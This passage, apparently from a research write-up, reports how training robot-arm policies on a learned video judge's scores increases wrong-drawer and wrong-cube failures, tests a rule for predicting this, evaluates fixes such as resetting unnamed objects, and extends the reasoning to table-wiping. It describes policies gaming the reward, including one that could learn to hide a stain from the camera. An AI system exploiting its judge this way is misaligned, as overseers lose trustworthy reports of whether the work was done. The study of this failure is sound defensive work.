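Opening the wrong drawer scores slightly less than opening the right one but almost twice the average, so training makes both more common and attempts that open neither less common. With β = 0.5, a calculation using only the average scores gives an increase from 17% to 30% of attempts for the right drawer and from 14% to 23% for the wrong one. After the actual training runs, the figures were about 27% and 25%.

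With stronger optimization, the highest-scoring outcome becomes dominant. In a separate experiment, the algorithm could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, from which the policy generated its movements. In one run with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Wrong-object failures became more common in 11 of the 20 runs, which included a second task and another reward model.

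The second task was a harder test of the rule. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a cube of nearly the same red beside it. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. The researchers predicted that training would favour the wrong cube only if it was in that position.

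All of the predictions, which were made before training, were correct. With the wrong cube in the favoured position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes were swapped, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The judge, the instruction and the cubes were the same in both arrangements, so testing the judge in one would have poorly predicted the results in the other.

An engineer can apply the rule before training, using one round of attempts by the starting policy (between 120 and 512 attempts in these studies). Someone sorts the attempts by outcome, and the judge scores them. If a type of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace, training will probably make it more common. The rule was correct in all nine studies where the researchers tried it, though they made two of those predictions after training. It applies only to failures that the starting policy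 already produces and that someone counts separately.

### Putting the other objects back

The wrong-drawer failures scored well because a drawer had visibly opened. The fix described earlier removes this source of credit by having Robometer score images with the unnamed objects back in place. To make these images, the software copies the simulator's state after each attempt, resets those objects and renders the eight frames again.

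The average score of wrong-drawer failures dropped from .61 to .19, while the average for successes fell only from .64 to .61. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's completion signal. On the real arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, although the researchers ran those trials later than the others. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the arm no longer stacked the wrong cube, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

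Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, also failed. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer more than that, and after training with this rule the arm succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts, down from 88.

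Resetting objects requires a simulator and an instruction that names the right objects. The researchers also trained a task-specific success classifier on attempts labelled by the simulator. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score prevented the increase in wrong-drawer failures when training started from a different policy. The classifier worked just as well without Robometer, which suggests that Robometer added little once a good detector for the task was available.

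### Judging a clean table

These results come from tasks with drawers and cubes, which don't leave residue, so applying them to cleaning is inference. The rule for predicting failures applies most directly. Suppose a robot has to wipe up juice, and its starting policy cleans the table in 20% of attempts, spreads the juice into a thin film in 15%, and barely touches it in 65%. If a judge scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the average score is 0.33. The film scores well above that, so training would probably produce more films as well as more clean tables.

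Finding this out beforehand depends on how someone sorts the attempts. A person could sort the drawer attempts by watching the videos. For the table, that person may be no more able than the judge to see a dried film of juice, so somebody would have to touch the surface or rub it with a white cloth. The swab tests that hospitals use could also work.

Video of the whole attempt should show whether crumbs went into the bin or onto the floor if the judge sees enough of it. Eight frames spread evenly over a 40-second wipe are almost six seconds apart, and a crumb falls from a table to the floor in less than half a second. Resetting unnamed objects wouldn't help here, because the instruction names the crumbs.

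A view blocked by the arm is easier to deal with. The judges in the benchmark couldn't report that their view was blocked, so they could easily judge a job finished when the arm was hiding a stain. Engineers could have a fixed program move the arm and the cloth out of the way before the camera takes the final image. The program should be separate from the policy, which could otherwise learn to stop the arm where it still hides a stain. In a simulator, the software could leave the arm and the cloth out of the rendered image, so that covering a stain with them would earn no reward. A rule against moving anything else on the table would probably be too strict, as it was with the drawers, because an arm wiping around plates will nudge some of them.

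Before training a robot on a judge's scores, engineers could test whether those scores rise simply because time has passed. They could film an arm rubbing a stain that doesn't come off, for as long as a normal wipe takes, and check that the score stays low. They could also film someone spilling coffee on a clean table and check that the score falls. The benchmark results suggest that many current judges would fail at least one of these tests.

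Given those results, a single score for the whole attempt, based on a clear final view, looks like a safer reward for wiping than a score at every step. It would still need checking against the starting policy's failures, because Robometer's drawer score was also a single number given at the end.
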